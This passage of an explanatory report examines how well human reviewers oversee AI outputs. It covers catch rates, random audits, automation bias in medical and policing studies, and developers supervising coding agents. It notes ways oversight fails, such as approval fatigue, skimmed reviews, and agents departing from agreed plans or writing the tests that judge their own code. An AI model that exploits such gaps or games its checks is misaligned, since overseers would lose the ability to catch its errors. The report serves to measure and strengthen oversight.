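Other trials have divided the work differently. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of the two radiologists with AI and found about as many cancers or more, according to the research review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The review advises against averaging the results of such trials, because they addressed different questions.

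The UK is now running a much larger test. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* announced in November 2026 that nearly 700,000 women would take part over three years, to see whether most scans need only one specialist. According to NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?*, the trial will compare having AI grade the scans before specialists see them with having it examine them afterwards. This could give better evidence on whether reviewers should see an AI's assessment before making their own.

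### Why some unflagged outputs need a random check

In earlier studies that Lång and colleagues cite, scans with a score of 10 included 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found, but only 45% of those that appeared between screenings. Researchers know about the cancers that screening missed because those women were later diagnosed. A lender has no equivalent record of the applicants it wrongly refuses, since they may borrow elsewhere.

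Without such a record, the organisation has to check some unflagged outputs itself. If reviewers see only flagged outputs, they will find fewer errors both when the system improves and when the flagging stops working. Yorke could tell these two cases apart only because people had already assigned a topic to every question.

The sample has to be random. Reviewers who pick out suspicious-looking outputs may find errors, but those errors won't show how common mistakes are among the outputs that look fine. In the US food-benefit programme, states draw a random sample of households each month. Auditors interview these households again and collect new information, which is how they learn of jobs that applicants never reported. The simulation's risk model was trained on these audits, so it could assign a high risk to cases whose files contained nothing for an AI system to flag.

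The invented organisation could set aside 15 of its 150 weekly reviews for this, ten for outputs with unknown sources and five for routine ones. It would give up about £420 of its £10,100 weekly gain. After 20 weeks it would have checked 200 outputs with unknown sources. If 8% are wrong, as it assumed, it should find about 16 errors. If it finds 32, the true rate is probably nearer 16%. At that rate, reviewing one of these outputs gains £29, more than reviewing an ambiguous one.

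These checks need to be more thorough than ordinary reviews, and may cost more than £15 each. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors would find only about ten of the 16, and the organisation would conclude that its sources were better than they are. Whoever checks the sample should open the original documents even when nothing looks wrong.

Reviewers who check only a small sample will probably miss rare, ruinous errors. If one routine output in 5,000 contained such an error, five checks a week would take about 19 years on average to reach one. For errors like that, the organisation needs a safeguard that applies to every output, such as a payment limit on the bank account.

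## Testing whether closer review catches errors

The organisation in the last example assumed that reviewers catch 60% of errors when it ranked its reviews. If they caught only 10%, each high-stakes review would lose £149 instead of gaining £151. The weekly report wouldn't show the difference, because staff would still complete 150 reviews.

Some critics think most human oversight is like this. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies demand, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms. An agency can adopt an inaccurate or unfair tool, point to the official who approves each decision, and face less scrutiny than it would with no safeguard.

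The second criticism depends on the first, because an agency that can show its officials stop most of the wrong decisions has good reason to cite their review as a safeguard. Under Green's argument, whoever relies on a reviewer therefore has the burden of proof, and the reviewer's performance can be measured.

### People and AI together, compared with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is roughly what a reviewer does.

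Few of those experiments used models like current ones. The same team's update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage, so some of the numbers may be wrong, though such errors would be unlikely to reproduce the 2024 pattern.

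An organisation that compares how its staff perform with and without AI will usually find that they do better with it, even if the AI would have done better alone. To test whether review improves AI outputs, the organisation has to compare reviewed outputs with unreviewed ones.

Neither analysis shows that review is generally a mistake. Matching the better of the human or the AI working alone is a hard standard, since an organisation may not know in advance which is better. The averages also don't distinguish minor errors from serious ones. A reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy can still be worth having if they catch the most serious errors.

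### Doctors and officials who received wrong advice

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer multiple-choice questions about skin conditions. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

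The published counts also show how the doctors did as reviewers of the AI:

| | When the AI was right (644 decisions) | When the AI was wrong (92 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right before seeing its answer | 473 | 48 |
| Doctor right afterwards | 577 | 31 |

The doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the AI was wrong, a catch rate of 34%. They rejected the AI's answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, a wrongful override rate of about 10%. The AI alone would have made 92 mistakes, and the doctors with the AI made 128. Doctors using the AI did better than doctors alone but worse than the AI alone, as the pooled results would suggest.

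Deciding first didn't fully protect the doctors. They had the right answer in 48 of the 92 cases before the AI contradicted them, but gave it up in 17 of those. They kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they saw a source that seemed to support the wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw none. These numbers are small, and the sources weren't assigned at random, so the questions with convincing sources may also have been harder. The doctors also had no patient in front of them, so they had no information that the AI lacked.

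Other medical trials had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. It also describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional resources, but they weren't shown to do better than the AI alone.

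*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial. Pathologists adopted a wrong AI prediction and lost accuracy in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those observations, so the relevant figure for a catch rate is 12 in 120, or 10%. Even the 10% leaves out any case in which the pathologist would have been wrong anyway.

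Most of the evidence on officials measures how often they agree with a system's recommendations. VioGén is a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. An external audit cited by EDPS found that police officers followed its recommendations 95% of the time. As with the Catalan prison system, that figure doesn't show how carefully they checked.

### Checking answers that are right three times out of four

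Reviewers usually know that the system is mostly right, and this knowledge can bias them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants had little relevant knowledge, and the AI was right on 75% of the questions.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, talked with the AI, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but the AI was more accurate than that, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. Half of them had also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. That group was more accurate when the AI was wrong, but its higher overall accuracy (73% against 69%) could be due to chance.

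The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers each checked 48 answers from GPT-4, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online. They were right 73% to 74% of the time, no better than the AI. The research made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people took confirmation of any one claim as support for the whole answer.

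Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to research, written by the same AI. The list didn't help, and experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert to anything useful.

Ten other people did the research without seeing the AI's answers. They also averaged 73%, but two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but the spread is a reason to choose reviewers by measured results. The experiment as a whole is a reason not to assume that more time will fix a poor review. Telling reviewers to look for the fact that would prove the answer wrong probably helps more than giving them more time.

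### What developers check when they oversee software agents

These experiments gave people one answer at a time, but a software agent may change dozens of files before anyone reviews them. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who use such agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described their own work in July and August 2025, and they may have been less careful than they said.

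The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, listed files it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small pieces they could test separately. Afterwards they looked through the changed code, ran tests and asked for corrections. How closely they read the code depended on the project. One developer approved every line that would join a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

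The developers rarely watched the agent at work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. That may be sensible for small tasks that finish quickly. They also had to review the code again after each correction, since the agent might have changed something else, and they found the agent's code harder to understand than their own.

To cope with the volume, they relied on four rules of thumb:

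1. **If the plan is good, the work is good.** This fails when the agent departs from the plan.
2. **If the tests pass, the code is correct.** This holds only if the tests cover what matters, and the agent may have written them.
3. **A quick look will reveal problems.** It may reveal an unnecessary function, but a subtle mistake in a long change is easy to miss.
4. **In unfamiliar territory, trust the agent.** The developer then checks least where they are least able to spot an error.

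Dhanorkar and colleagues describe these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair for the first three, since a developer who carefully reviews the plan and the tests has at least checked something. The fourth is harder to defend. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". A record of his review would look the same as a record of an expert's review.

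The interviews don't show how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them, a habit often called approval fatigue. An approval rate wouldn't show it either, because most requests may deserve approval. An organisation can check its logs for approvals made too quickly for the person to have read the request, such as a two-second approval of a request that takes ten seconds to read. In a test environment where approval does no damage, it can also plant requests that anyone who read them would refuse, such as one to delete a folder unrelated to the task. If people approve those too, the remedy is to ask them less often, by blocking forbidden actions and allowing harmless ones without asking.

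### Twelve false assumptions about human overseers

Inattention is only one way for review to fail. EDPS lists 12 assumptions that organisations wrongly make about oversight, and illustrates each with a case:

| False assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| The system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky |
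| It will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker missed signs of heart attacks |
| Automation doesn't influence people's judgement | Wrong AI ratings made radiologists read mammograms less accurately |
| A decision isn't automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham, England, often followed a tool's rating of whether a suspect would reoffend |
| Reviewers have the authority to decide | An advisory group had no power to change the UK exam regulator's grading algorithm in 2020 |
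| People and machines work better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a system that pushed the nose down |
| Reviewers have the means to override | Polish job advisers had too many cases, and some managers discouraged overrides |
| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse antidepressant treatments |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | Many doctors lacked the time or tools to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
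| Reviewers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |
| Reviewers are able to do it | An Uber safety driver was watching television when her self-driving car killed a pedestrian |
| Reviewers have the right intentions | Australian welfare staff issued automated debt notices without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume |

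These cases show that each assumption can fail, but not how often it does. Some of the assumptions hold in some settings, as the LSAT experiment showed for explanations. The list is most useful as questions to ask before measuring anything. A test with inserted errors can show whether reviewers notice mistakes, but not necessarily whether they would correct them in practice. The Polish advisers might have noticed every mistake and still left the decisions unchanged.

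EDPS also reports that the human-resources and banking professionals in the experiment tended to put their company's interests before fairness. More training in how the system works wouldn't change that.

### When checking takes as long as doing the work

Another objection is that even able and willing reviewers will never have the time. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing, argue that review made sense for tools with one narrow task. An officer who sees a risk score can add facts that the tool lacked without redoing its calculation. A general-purpose model instead writes the whole analysis that the officer would have written. To find an error in it, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out, and either way, real oversight uses up most of the time that the AI was supposed to save.

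The argument is strongest for summaries because they can leave things out. Suppose a caseworker takes 90 minutes to read and summarise a 40-page file. An AI system drafts the summary in a minute, and the caseworker checks each statement against the file in 25 minutes. This saves over an hour, but the check won't reveal omissions. To find those, the caseworker has to read the whole file, which takes 60 minutes and cuts the saving to about half an hour before any corrections.

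It is weaker where an answer is easier to check than to produce. The reviewer of the bakery loan could reject the memo after opening one set of accounts, without writing a memo of their own. An organisation can test whether a task is of this kind by timing both the review and the same work done without AI. If the work takes 90 minutes without AI and thorough review takes 85, the AI isn't worth using for that task.

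Relins and Birks also doubt that organisations can reserve close review for high-stakes uses, because the stakes can change after the output is produced. A routine incident summary becomes high-stakes when a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child is at risk. Organisations could mark the summary as unchecked and require a review before anyone uses it for such a decision, but this works only if the mark stays with the text when someone copies it into another document. Relins and Birks themselves want police forces to pause operational use of these models until there is better evidence.

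### Where review has worked

The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also contains the best reply to the critics. People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better.

One set of experiments used the same design to test people and an AI on two tasks, and the AI alone was 73% accurate on each. In identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

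Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. In the 2026 update, results were better where each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may have differed in other ways. The Swedish breast-screening trial divided the work by using AI scores to assign radiologists.

The EDPS adds that showing people examples of the system's failures during training can reduce automation bias. This is cheaper than hiring, and the organisation can take the examples from its own corrected cases.

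This evidence favours reviewers who have better judgement than the system on the cases they see, or information that it lacks.

### How to measure a reviewer's performance

An organisation can find out which kind of reviewer it has by giving them cases with known answers:

1. Collect past outputs and establish the right answer for each from the original documents.
2. Put errors into some of them, of the kinds the system really makes.
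3. Mix these cases into the normal queue. Tell reviewers that tests take place, but not which cases they are, and stop every test case before it takes effect.
4. Work out the catch rate from the inserted errors and, separately, the wrongful override rate from the correct outputs.
5. Record the time spent on each case.
6. In ordinary work, compare how often reviewers override the system with how often a thorough random check finds it wrong.
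7. Repeat the test regularly, and after every change to the system.

The result of a test can depend on which errors are inserted. The people who checked emissions figures caught most of the apparent typing mistakes but missed most errors that required subject knowledge, so they would have passed a test made up only of typing mistakes. A test also covers only the kinds of error somebody thought to insert, so the organisation still needs its random checks to discover new kinds.

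The comparison in step 6 can expose a bad review without any inserted errors. If 5% of outputs are wrong and reviewers override only 1%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. But matching rates don't show that review is working, because reviewers who override 5% of outputs may be overriding correct outputs and missing the errors.

The share of test cases with errors also affects the results. EDPS warns that people become less vigilant when errors are rare, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in a test where one in ten cases has one than in a real queue where one in 200 does. Making errors rarer makes the test more realistic but slower. With one inserted error per 100 cases, a team that reviews 150 cases a week needs about 13 weeks to see 20 errors.

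Security staff who screen X-ray images are continually tested this way. Software called Threat Image Projection adds fictional threats to the images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they found each one. This measures their performance and keeps them attentive. An organisation that copies the method should keep inserting errors, because reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors once it stops.

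### An example with 200 reviews

Suppose the lender tests an analyst with 200 cases and inserts errors into 20 of them:

| | 20 inserted errors | 180 correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst overrides | 12 | 2 |
| Analyst accepts | 8 | 178 |

The catch rate is 12 in 20, or 60%, and the wrongful override rate is 2 in 180, or 1.1%. With the lender's usual figures (5% of decisions wrong, £2,000 per error and £15 per review), each review saves about £24.

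The analyst overrode 14 outputs in all. Another analyst might also override 14 but catch only four errors and reverse ten correct decisions. That analyst's reviews would lose about £101 each. A manager who looked only at the number of overrides couldn't tell the two analysts apart.

Even the first analyst's results are less certain than they look. With only 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 36% to 81%. The interval for the wrongful override rate runs from 0.1% to 4.0%. Each review would save about £64 if both true rates were at the good ends of these intervals, and lose about £55 if both were at the bad ends. The two rates are unlikely to both be so extreme, but the test can't show that the review is worth its cost.

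Most of that doubt comes from the wrongful override rate, even though the analyst saw nine times as many correct outputs as errors. The lender needs roughly 90 inserted errors to estimate a catch rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, and around 1,500 correct outputs to estimate a wrongful override rate of about 1% to within half a point. It can reach those numbers sooner by pooling results from several analysts, but the average may hide an analyst who catches almost nothing.

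The small sample also limits what the lender can conclude about individuals. If a colleague catches 15 of the 20 errors, the gap of three could easily be luck, but luck almost certainly wouldn't explain catching only two.

The lender should also repeat the test with each new version of the system, because the result may not hold once the system makes fewer errors. By the cost rule, an analyst whose reviews do more good than harm when 5% of decisions are wrong can do net harm when only 0.5% are.

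### Signs of failure and what to do about them

A poor result doesn't by itself show what to change. The pattern of mistakes and the time records often do:

| Sign | Likely problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide faster than anyone could read the file | A quota or deadline | More time per case, and no targets for volume |
| The catch rate falls late in the day or when the queue is long | Fatigue | Fewer cases |
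| Reviewers catch slips but miss errors of substance | Lack of expertise | Different reviewers |
| They reject many correct outputs | Distrust, or unclear standards | Feedback from cases with known answers, then different reviewers |
| They find errors in tests but change nothing in real cases | Lack of authority, or fear of blame | Power to override, and a manager who supports them |
| Thorough review takes as long as the original work | A task that is hard to check | No automation of that task |

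It makes sense to try one remedy at a time and repeat the test, since the obvious remedy may not work. The freelancers in Recchia's study had 20 minutes per answer and still didn't beat the AI, so doubling the time again might have doubled the cost without improving their results.

If no remedy works, the organisation has to decide whether it would use the system without a reviewer. For £30 refunds it probably would, and it can then review only a random sample. For loan refusals it may not. Suppose the lender's analysts have the payslips and all the time they ask for, but still catch only five of 20 wrongful refusals. Even if the true catch rate were 49%, the top of the confidence interval, about half of the wrongly refused applicants would still be denied a loan they should have had. The lender should then stop letting the system propose refusals and have its analysts decide those applications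 from the file.
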